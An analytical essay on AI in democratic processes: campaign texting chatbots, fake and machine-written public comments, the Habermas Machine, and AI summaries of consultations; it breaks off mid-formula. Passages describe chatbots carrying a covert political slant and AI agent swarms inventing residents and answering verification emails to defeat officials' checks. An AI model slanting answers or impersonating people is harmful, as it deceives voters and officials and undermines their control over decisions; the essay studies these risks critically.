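A growing number of US campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterms. Convos, which sells the service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had about 50 by July 2026, according to NPR's *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). The campaign supplies speeches, press releases and positions, and the chatbot sticks to that material. The Democratic firm Vector Political told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, which led to about 400 conversations.

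If one in 25 of Parsi's 400 conversations led someone to switch, he gained 16 votes. At the two response rates, getting 1.25 million conversations would take 72 to 107 million texts, or 14 to 21 for each adult in the state with five million adults. That would work only if people who had ignored the first ten texts were still as likely to answer the eleventh.

Small elections have the same problem. Suppose that a town of 50,000 people is about to vote to close its swimming pool by a margin of 200, and that one conversation in ten makes someone switch sides, as in Canada and Poland. The pool's defenders would need only 1,010 conversations, but at Parsi's response rate they would have to text about 58,000 people, which is more than the town's population, so they would do better to knock on doors.

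Of the few people who reply, Vector says 10% to 20% stay in the conversation for at least an hour. The chatbot told one woman that it was a digital assistant. She talked with it for more than half an hour, then described coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone about. An hour-long conversation could have a much larger effect than the short ones Lin and colleagues studied, but the companies' figures don't measure votes.

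Campaigns also learn from the conversations. Convos gives each voter a score from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone ready to volunteer. Parsi used the scores to find people who strongly disagreed with him, and phoned them himself. If candidates change their positions because of what voters tell a chatbot, voters gain some control over them. But campaigns can also use the scores to identify people they can safely ignore, which probably interests most candidates more.

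AI-made video ads were a much bigger business. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) cites an estimate that at least $187 million was spent on them in the midterms, over 90% of it supporting Republicans, many of whom lost. The losses are weak evidence that the ads failed, since campaigns may spend most where they are in trouble, and the candidates might have lost by more without the ads.

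*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, concludes that AI disinformation has again failed to disrupt an election. This is probably right about large-scale disruption, but a shift of half a percentage point would decide some races, and nobody could detect it from the results. To measure it, campaigns would have to choose at random whom to text and then compare those people with the rest. US voter records would show whether the texts had raised turnout, but finding out whom people voted for would require a survey.

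### How people react to knowing that it is an AI

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, chatbots that introduced themselves as AI were as persuasive as those that claimed to be human. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that they were talking to an AI.

It is less clear whether participants knew what the chatbot was trying to do. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, says they were aware that the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the study's supplement, the researchers told the Americans that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its real instructions only afterwards. This could matter a lot, because a chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment lost about half its effect when people saw its instructions. A campaign that was honest about its aims might get fewer than one in 25 to switch.

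Campaigns that use chatbots may also lose goodwill among people who never talk to one. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the US and the UK to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them. When the campaign used an AI chatbot instead of a human, people rated the contact about 0.6 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale and thought worse of the organisation behind it, but they were no less willing to take part. Being open about wanting to persuade people increased their sense that the contact threatened their freedom much more than using AI did.

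These encounters were imagined, and people may be more forgiving, or more annoyed, when they get a real text. But it wouldn't take many annoyed people to cancel out the gains. Parsi's campaign texted some 22,600 people who never got into a conversation. If just 17 of them had planned to vote for him but were annoyed enough to switch to his opponent, the texts would have lost him more votes than our assumed 16 switchers brought in.

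### Voters who start the conversation themselves

The objection about reach is much weaker when voters go to the chatbot themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. No campaign had to pay for his attention. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users use them to search for information.

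ChatGPT told Johnson that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, and offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. An accurate comparison helps him vote according to his considered aims, particularly in minor races that newspapers barely cover. But McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots have recommended candidates and given wrong information about voting.

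Campaigns have noticed that they can influence these answers. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots often didn't recognise the office as real. He got profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents, to give the chatbots a source showing there was a race. The profiles helped everyone, but a candidate could use the same method to spread a flattering story.

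The companies that make the chatbots could have a much larger influence. In a state with five million adults, about 1.05 million people would use chatbots to look for information if usage matched the national figures. If they all asked about the election, and the chatbots argued for one candidate as hard as Lin and colleagues' did, about 42,000 might switch. That is close to the 50,001 needed to overturn a margin of 100,000, with no spending on advertising. Somebody would surely notice such open campaigning, but a slant with a tenth of the effect would be harder to spot and could still move 4,200 votes, enough to decide a close race.

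A company might introduce such a slant on purpose, or the slant might come from the training data without anyone choosing it. Researchers can look for a slant by asking the chatbots about thousands of races and comparing how they describe each side. A slant that appeared only after a user had spent an hour explaining their political beliefs, as Johnson did, would be harder to detect.

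## Machine-written comments in public consultations

Unlike a chatbot that canvasses voters, someone who wants to influence a regulator doesn't need to find people willing to talk, because officials often judge public opinion by the messages they receive. In a public consultation, an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before it decides. If invented letters pass as real, officials get a false picture of public opinion even though no one's opinion has changed. The public then has less control over the decision, because officials can't follow its wishes without knowing what they are.

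### The fake comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

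Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, describes where the fake comments on net neutrality came from. An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, at about 50 cents each. The campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketing. These firms copied names and addresses they already had and said the people had agreed to take part. One firm used details stolen in a data breach. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality, and investigators couldn't trace another 1.6 million.

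Kreps and Kriner note in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts accounted for 38% of all submissions. So someone can flood a consultation with little writing and without near-human language ability.

The fake comments probably didn't change the decision. The FCC had proposed the repeal before they arrived, and those on the two sides roughly cancelled out. A planning document quoted in Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* described the industry's comments as "cover" for a repeal that the FCC already wanted. But if 18 million fake comments made little difference, the four million or so genuine ones may not have made much either.

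Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and Insurance Journal (2023) reported settlements with three more, worth about $615,000. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, and concluded that they had broken no law.

Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment count on a US consultation without writing extra comments. The form on regulations.gov, the federal government's main consultation site, asked anyone attaching comments from several people how many the submission represented, and added that number to the public total. It accepted any number up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tried this on one consultation, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. They also found a maintenance order for a single Airbus model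 with 656,575 comments received and four posted. They couldn't prove that anyone had inflated that number, but they couldn't think of another explanation.

### Letters to 7,200 legislators

An LLM can easily avoid the repetition that exposed the 2017 campaign. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether officials would notice machine-written letters. They had students write left-wing and right-wing letters to state legislators on six issues, then had OpenAI's GPT-3 write new ones using these as examples. They sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies.

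Legislators answered 17.3% of the letters written by humans and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The response rates were practically the same on gun control and health policy. GPT-3's letters had a slightly higher response rate on education, though that could be chance. Their rate was lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but only by about four percentage points.

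The overall gap is probably real given the number of emails, so some offices did notice something. One letter began with "Rebecca Johnson", who was described as "a single father". In another, the writer claimed to own a rifle and then seemed to change sides halfway through. Current models rarely make such mistakes. A model with access to a voter list could also mention the right street and school, the kind of local detail that Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look for.

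A reply shows only that an office thought a letter worth answering. Staff handle much of the mail, so the legislator may not have read the letter, let alone changed a vote because of it. Five letters is also far fewer than a legislator would receive in a mass campaign.

### The Southern California air rules

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have charged manufacturers a fee on gas appliances and set sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on the board's agenda get a handful of comments.

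The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California's main gas utility. He didn't answer questions about who had paid.

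It isn't clear how many of the named senders had agreed to the comments. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that the district's staff contacted 172 of them and got five replies. Two people confirmed their letters, and three said they knew nothing about them. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three had forgotten. A Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), correctly says that a majority of respondents denied sending the comments, but that majority was three people. People who had never written may also have been more likely to reply, out of surprise or annoyance.

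Clevinger says the firm approached more than half a million people. If so, about 4% responded, which is plausible for a prewritten letter. Other details look worse for CiviClick. Several messages that appeared to be from different people came from a single CiviClick address. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, though this might only reflect a carelessly written template.

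It is also unclear what AI contributed. After the story came out, Clevinger said that AI had not written these letters, although his company uses it to write letters in other campaigns. An earlier version of the story, in Government Technology, still carries the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the evidence does not establish that AI generated the comments or that they swayed the decision.

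People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said they had made a "massive difference", but he was advertising his services in a sponsored article. The board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to take it to court, nearly 40 local governments objected, and one member who voted no said the rules would raise the cost of household appliances. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted for them. The emails could have changed those two votes, but nobody has shown that they did.

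Even if every email was genuine, only about one in 850 of the district's residents sent one. A board would have been wrong to treat the emails as representative of public opinion, whether or not AI was involved.

### A text, a name and a way in

Similar cases have turned up elsewhere. Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area said they had never sent the emails that opposed clean air rules in their names. The campaign had used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the constituents had no idea what the replies were about. WVXU's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026) describes at least 34 comments from people who apparently gave false names or addresses, with no sign that AI was involved. In Coweta, Oklahoma, the city council received nearly 300 almost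 identical messages in favour of a data centre. One bore the name of a council member's dead relative, according to The Blaze's *Nothing says fake grassroots like an email from a corpse* (2026), an opinion column that sides with the project's opponents. The developer gave up on the project in March 2026.

A fake comment needs a text, a name and a way to reach the official. LLMs make only the text easier to produce, and that was never the hard part, because a campaign can send the same paragraph a million times. In North Carolina and Coweta, officials discovered the problem by writing back to the supposed senders, which would have worked however well the comments were written.

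But unique text defeats software that looks for duplicates. Wilkins notes in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that CiviClick advertises an AI message generator that randomises the wording and offers unlimited subject lines. An LLM can also vary the arguments, which matters because US law doesn't require federal agencies to consider how many comments they get. The focus is on the substance of each distinct argument, as Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* This protects an agency against a million copies of one letter, but not against the work of reading ten thousand different ones. Some of those might make good points, which are worth considering whoever wrote them, so the danger is more that the letters will delay the agency than that they will deceive it.

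The number of public comments on federal rules was rising steeply long before LLMs, so much of the growth has other causes. Marcum and Paine count an average of about 46,000 published comments a year on regulations.gov from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. A few controversial rules attract most of the comments. These averages are too coarse to show whether the number jumped when ChatGPT was released.

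### Why genuine letters lose value

Kreps and Kriner point out that politicians used to learn something from a letter because it took effort to write. Somebody who spent an evening writing about a swimming pool presumably cared about it. When letters take no effort to write, receiving many of them no longer shows that many people care.

Suppose the town council used to think there was an 80% chance of getting at least 300 letters about the pool if residents cared about it, and a 10% chance if they didn't. A councillor who was 50% sure that residents cared should become 89% sure after the council gets that many letters. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that somebody with an LLM will send 300 letters whatever residents think. The chance of getting that many letters rises to 90% if residents care and 55% if they don't, so the same councillor should become only 62% sure.

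Even if all 300 letters in this example are genuine, the people who wrote them lose influence because somebody might have faked them. The developer who wants the site loses much less, because councillors know the developer's lobbyist personally. Discounting letters therefore favours people who have other ways of being heard. It also gives officials an excuse to dismiss real opposition as the work of bots.

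Kreps and Kriner predicted that officials would become more sceptical but didn't measure whether they have. Residents might also decide not to write. The Social Science Research Council describes a planned survey experiment on whether people feel differently about contacting politicians once they know AI may be writing some of the mail.

### AI swarms

A further worry is that AI could sustain fake identities beyond a single letter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm could join local groups months before a consultation and make it seem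 that people who normally disagree have reached the same view.

The article is mostly a forecast, and it calls its accounts of harm conditional claims. Its evidence supports parts of the forecast: laboratory studies in which LLMs changed firmly held beliefs, simulations of interacting agents, and a propaganda operation that used AI to publish more without becoming less credible. It also discusses Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, where 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this to illustrate limits that human-run operations face and AI could overcome. But it could equally illustrate how hard it is to get people's attention, which would also be a problem for an AI swarm.

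Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that by October 2026 there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect operations combining human strategists with AI to come first. They also warn that policymakers who use social media to gauge public feeling could mistake an artificial consensus for national opinion. An official who reads only the comments on one proposed rule could make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

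The important difference for consultations is that an agent can reply to emails. The checks in Southern California and Coweta relied on real people receiving a message that puzzled them. If a swarm of agents had invented the residents and controlled their email addresses, all 172 might have promptly confirmed their letters. Doing this would take planning and access to accounts as well as good writing.

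### Checking who is speaking

The simplest identity check is to email each commenter a link and count the comment only if they click it. This would stop campaigns from submitting comments under names taken from a marketing list. It would also avoid the air district's problem, which was that nobody could tell what the silence of 167 people meant. But it wouldn't stop a swarm with its own mailboxes, and it would exclude people without email.

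Stronger checks, such as official identification, would stop most invented residents, but they would burden people who have good reasons to be careful about identifying themselves. Marcum and Paine mention a 2026 Census Bureau proposal to leave undocumented immigrants out of the population counts that determine each state's seats in Congress. If commenting required identification, the people most affected would have to identify themselves to the federal government to object. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues add that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They suggest letting people prove that they are real without publishing their names. This seems the best compromise for a consultation, if people trust whoever does the checking.

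Identity checks don't show whether the named person wrote the letter or agrees with it. To address this, the New York Attorney General's office recommended requiring advocacy groups to obtain valid consent and holding them and their vendors accountable for what they submit. An agency could ask a campaign for its consent records and phone a few dozen of the people named in them. Honest campaigns would have some extra paperwork, which would burden small residents' groups more than large lobbying firms.

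Disclosure rules are cheaper, but they can easily target the wrong thing. Since 2019, California has required disclosure when bots are used to influence people on political or commercial matters. The law covers automated online accounts and doesn't mention AI, so it fits poorly with an email sent in a real resident's name. If every AI-written comment had to carry a label, a fraudster could easily ignore the rule. A resident who used an LLM because their English was poor would comply, and officials might then take the letter less seriously. Software that detects AI text can also harm honest residents. Kreps and Kriner cite accuracy rates close to 90%, which could mean wrongly flagging about 100 of every 1,000 letters that people wrote themselves. It would be more useful to know who organised and paid for a campaign, which the air board still didn't know when it voted.

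Officials can also measure opinion with polls instead of relying on letters. If the council phones 400 randomly chosen residents and most of them answer, the result will usually be within about five percentage points of what the whole town would say. Sending more mail can't change the result, because the council chooses whom to ask. Kreps and Kriner recommend polls for this reason, along with more town meetings. But polls cost money, and many people don't answer unknown numbers. Polls also miss knowledge that only a few people have. The one resident who has seen the cracks in the pool roof probably won't be among the 400. Meetings are better at bringing out such information, but they favour people with free evenings.

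A council could poll residents to find out how many want the pool, and read the letters only for reasons and facts. Federal agencies are already supposed to read public comments in something like this way. On 26 October 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, opened a study of how they process comments. The National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* reports that the study's notice mentions "algorithmic tools" but not AI specifically, and that the public can respond by email until 28 December. An agency with a million different comments to read will probably want an LLM to summarise them, and officials would then depend on the summary to know what people had said.

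## The Habermas Machine and who drafts a group's decision

Nobody at an agency can read a million comments, so much of what the public tells its government has never had a chance of affecting decisions. This is the basis of the best argument that AI's language ability could give people more control over collective decisions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of the US rules for allocating donated kidneys. Through debate, patients, doctors and advocates developed a new system that doctors and patient groups widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

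The political scientist James Fishkin describes the underlying problem as a trilemma. A democratic procedure can include everyone, count everyone equally and get people to think an issue through, but it is hard to do all three at once. An election includes everyone but doesn't require anyone to deliberate. A citizens' assembly has randomly chosen residents discuss an issue at length, but it leaves out nearly everyone else. If a machine could take in what thousands of people think and give them back something worth discussing, decisions might follow people's considered aims more closely than they do now.

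### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The best-known attempt to build such a machine is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. The participants never talk to one another. Instead, the machine acts like a mediator who meets each side in private.

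Suppose five residents are discussing whether their town should keep its swimming pool:

1. Each resident privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. An LLM reads the five paragraphs and writes 16 candidate statements on behalf of the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each resident would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that resident wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and picks a winner. The rule, known as the Schulze method, compares every pair of candidates and doesn't let near-identical ones split the vote.
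5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners. The residents rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's initial statement.
6. Each resident writes a critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, the residents rank those too, and finally they choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. A simulated election selects the statements that residents see, and residents then choose one of them in a real election.

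The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to statements that people endorsed. They also tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, with instructions but no special training, and it did worse. So the machine's success depends more on predicting what each person will accept than on writing fluently.

### What happened in the experiments

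In total, 5,734 UK adults took part. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This lead is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs; professionals might have done better. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

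The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Deliberating through the machine raised agreement by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. But it did seem to rise when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may explain the increase more than the AI does.

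Minority opinions got slightly more than their share of weight in the revised statements. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. Yet opinions tended to move towards the majority, which grew in about 30% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to change their views, so the shift could be ordinary persuasion.

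The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Habermas might have hoped for this, but a biased machine could also have caused it. The researchers found no statistically clear link between the slant of a group's statements and the way its members moved. However, the estimate did point towards a link, and the assembly was too small to rule out a modest effect, which would be important if a whole country used the machine.

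The assembly was a research exercise and lacked the expert witnesses that such assemblies normally hear. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues still regard it as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when something political was at stake. The method depends on people writing what they really think. A property developer who had used the machine a few times might learn which exaggerations change the final statement.

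### Is agreement the right goal?

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several criticisms from 2025. Volpe objects that Habermas never argued that deliberation should be designed to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of political questions.

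The criticism of consensus seems right that a group can agree on a statement without getting closer to a decision. All five residents could endorse a statement that the town values leisure and must live within its budget, and be no closer to deciding about the pool. Tessler and colleagues accept that maximising endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. They reply that a statement can also record a group's disagreements, which would be useful to a council about to vote. But the developers trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, and people may not like endorsing a list of their disagreements.

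Other researchers want AI to do more of the deliberating. *Agora* (2026) cites McKinney, who identifies eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies, from helping to set the agenda to writing consensus statements. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion.

Some evidence suggests that such representatives would agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an LLM that started from that person's answer. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups had reached full consensus, depending on how their discussions are scored. The AI groups' rate was 34 to 44 percentage points higher in the two comparisons that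 best corrected for differences in how people and AIs took part. The AI groups' agreement also didn't indicate whether they had the right answer. Results from a logic puzzle may not carry over to politics, but they are a good reason to keep the step where real residents vote.

### Choosing the winner by choosing the order

Residents using the Habermas Machine can rank only the statements it shows them. Whoever draws up the options has some control over the outcome, even if every vote is free and honest.

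Suppose the council lets a committee of three decide what to do with the pool. The committee can repair the old pool (A), build a smaller one (B), or close the old one and sell the site (C).

- Voter 1 likes the old pool, and prefers A to B to C.
- Voter 2 wants a new pool but would rather have none than spend money on the old building, and so prefers B to C to A.
- Voter 3 wants to sell, but thinks repairs would at least be cheaper than a new building, and prefers C to A to B.

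The clerk puts two options to a vote, and then puts the winner against the option that is left.

| First vote | Result | Second vote | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 2–1 | A against C | C: close the pool |
| B against C | B wins 2–1 | B against A | A: repair it |
| C against A | C wins 2–1 | C against B | B: build a smaller one |

In the first row, voters 1 and 3 prefer repairing the pool to building a new one, so A wins the first vote. Voters 2 and 3 then prefer closing the pool to repairing it, so C wins the second. The other rows work the same way, and the option left out of the first vote always wins. A clerk who wants the pool closed only has to suggest that the town decide what kind of pool it would have before deciding whether to have one. The suggestion sounds reasonable, and it works without the clerk lying or anyone changing their mind.

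The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century, and they seem to be rare in real elections. Usually one option would beat each of the others, so it wins in any order. But it can't win if the clerk leaves it off the list, so leaving options out is a more dependable way to control a vote than reordering them. Detailed texts also give a drafter more room to steer the outcome. In the 1970s, Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved that when proposals can vary in several ways at once, such as cost, size and location, usually no option beats all the others. A series of majority votes can then lead from almost any policy to almost any other.

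Voters can defend themselves by thinking ahead. In the first row, voter 1 can see that A will lose to C, and can vote for B instead, which then beats C. But a clerk who expected this could get C by starting with B against C. Either way, the clerk needs a good guess at how each voter ranks the options, and the Habermas Machine has a model that makes such guesses. An honest mediator can use the model to find a statement that people will accept, but it could also help a dishonest clerk find the order of votes that closes the pool.

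The machine's own voting rule isn't open to this trick, because it compares all the pairs at once. With these three voters, the result would be a tie. The weak point is the list of candidate statements. The developers kept the machine from proposing the same statement twice, but did nothing else to make the list represent the group's range of views. They acknowledge that people could feel poorly represented by the candidates even if the voting were fair.

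### AI summaries of consultations

A summary can leave out options before anyone starts drafting. If officials never learn that residents offered to run the pool as a cooperative, nobody will put that option to a vote.

The UK government has built an AI tool, Consult, to summarise what people say in public consultations. It identifies common themes in the answers to each question, officials edit the list, and an LLM then labels each answer with the themes it mentions. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a live consultation, with about 2,000 responses to the Scottish Government on cosmetic procedures such as Botox. Reviewers checked the themes Consult had chosen for every answer and left them unchanged for 60% of answers. In an earlier test, two human reviewers working separately had chosen exactly the same themes about as often. But reviewers in the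 live test could see Consult's choices and spent a median of 23 seconds checking each answer, so they may have missed some mistakes.

Consult was much worse at identifying points that were missing from the list. It used the label "Other", which marked answers containing such a point, 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where the reviewers added this label, they removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Some of the 793 were the reviewers' mistakes, and they later found that most of the missing points had been on a longer list that Consult had produced before condensing it. But an official who read only the results would have thought that hundreds of people had given no reason, when many of them had given one that wasn't on the list.

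Makinson and colleagues say these differences had a negligible effect on the themes' ranking. This is mostly fair, but in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. On the question they use as an example, Consult and the reviewers ranked different themes first.

Consult's biggest job so far was a 2025 review of the water industry in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts checked the results in just 22 hours. Consult reportedly agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors the tool, because it is easier to match either of two groups than to match one specific group. On a fairer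 measure in the announcement's notes, where 1 is perfect agreement, Consult still came out slightly ahead, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, compared with 0.74 between the groups.

The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, reports that about 96% of the responses came through four organised campaigns, and that policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. This is a sensible use of the experts' time, but it means that most members of the public had their responses read by an LLM rather than a person.

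Summaries can also misrepresent people more systematically. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 LLMs on 3,000 opinions from Americans and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The Habermas Machine gave minorities slightly more than their share, probably because it let them object to the first draft. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that LLMs summarising European Parliament debates neglected people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Summarising in stages reduced this. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported that a second British tool, which the department uses, was less accurate for some demographic groups.

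A summary can also hide disagreement. Canada's government used four LLMs to analyse 64,600 responses to a consultation on AI policy, along with 32 reports from its own expert advisers. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) compares the experts' reports with the government's summary. The experts disagreed about how fast and how strictly to regulate AI, but the summary presented the matter as settled. It is unclear whether the LLMs or the officials left out the disagreement, since governments wrote bland summaries before they had AI. Geist also used chatbots to summarise the reports, so this was partly a comparison between AI summaries. He could make the comparison only because the government had published the experts' reports, which it hadn't done with the public's responses.

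### Who can change an AI's draft

Under the UK's rules, Consult does not make decisions. *Consult*, a transparency record from the science and technology department (DSIT), states that officials can edit anything the tool produces and must check its output before using it in a report. The record also notes unresolved legal concerns about making sure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered". The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says that the tool is being used on a small number of live consultations and should become more widely available in 2027.

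In the Scottish case, many people could still change the outcome after an AI had summarised the consultation. Ministers introduced a bill on cosmetic procedures in October 2025. The Scottish Parliament's *Non-surgical Procedures and Functions of Medical Reviewers (Scotland) Bill* explains that a bill falls if members vote against its general principles. Members approved this bill's principles, amended it and passed it with 124 votes in favour and two abstentions, as Aesthetics Journal's *Scottish Parliament passes Non-surgical Procedures Bill* reports. If Consult had missed an important objection, a clinic owner could still have raised it with any of those members.

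On 14 April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to help write new laws and revise old ones, overseen by a new Regulatory Intelligence Office (Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025)). The system is supposed to link the country's laws to court rulings and government services, track their effects and suggest changes. BABL AI's *UAE Launches World’s First AI-Powered Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* adds that the office belongs to the Cabinet's General Secretariat and aims to cut drafting time by up to 70%. In a white paper, the government promises human oversight and puts coherent law ahead of "faster law", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The lawyer Al Ahdal says the AI produces first drafts that human lawmakers then edit.

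Only a few people therefore keep the power to reject these drafts. Under the UAE's constitution, the Cabinet prepares federal laws and the Federal National Council debates them. The Council can propose changes or reject a bill, but the president and the Supreme Council, which consists of the rulers of the seven emirates, can enact it anyway. Half of the Federal National Council's 40 members are appointed. Ordinary residents had little control over legislation before 2025, so AI can't take much control away from them. It is more likely to shift influence within the government, towards the office that decides what the system looks for and which problems are worth fixing.

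Most governments are trying more modest uses of AI. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that Italy's Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, and that New Zealand's drafting office has tested using it to write first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill.

### Keeping the group in charge

A right to reject a draft gives less control than it seems to. Suppose most councillors would like to spend £2 million on repairing the pool, but the clerk drafts a proposal to spend £3.9 million, and nothing will be spent if they reject it. They will probably accept, because £3.9 million is slightly closer to what they want than zero. If they can amend the draft, somebody will propose £2 million and win. Scottish legislators could amend the cosmetics bill. But ministers make much of British law as regulations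 under existing Acts, and Parliament can normally approve or reject these but not amend them. An AI would therefore have more influence drafting regulations than drafting bills.

Competing drafts help for the same reason, by giving people more options. The best evidence is that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two-thirds of the time. In a further test, they preferred revisions that took their critiques into account to ones that didn't. This shows that people get a text they like better when they can criticise a draft and choose between versions, but not that they would be safe from a biased drafter, because the same machine wrote every version. A council would get more protection by letting the pool's defenders and the developer each submit a draft, using whatever AI they like, though none of these studies tested that.

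Officials can audit a summary by reading a random sample of the original letters. If a share q of the letters makes a point that the summary omits, the chance of finding at least one such letter in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

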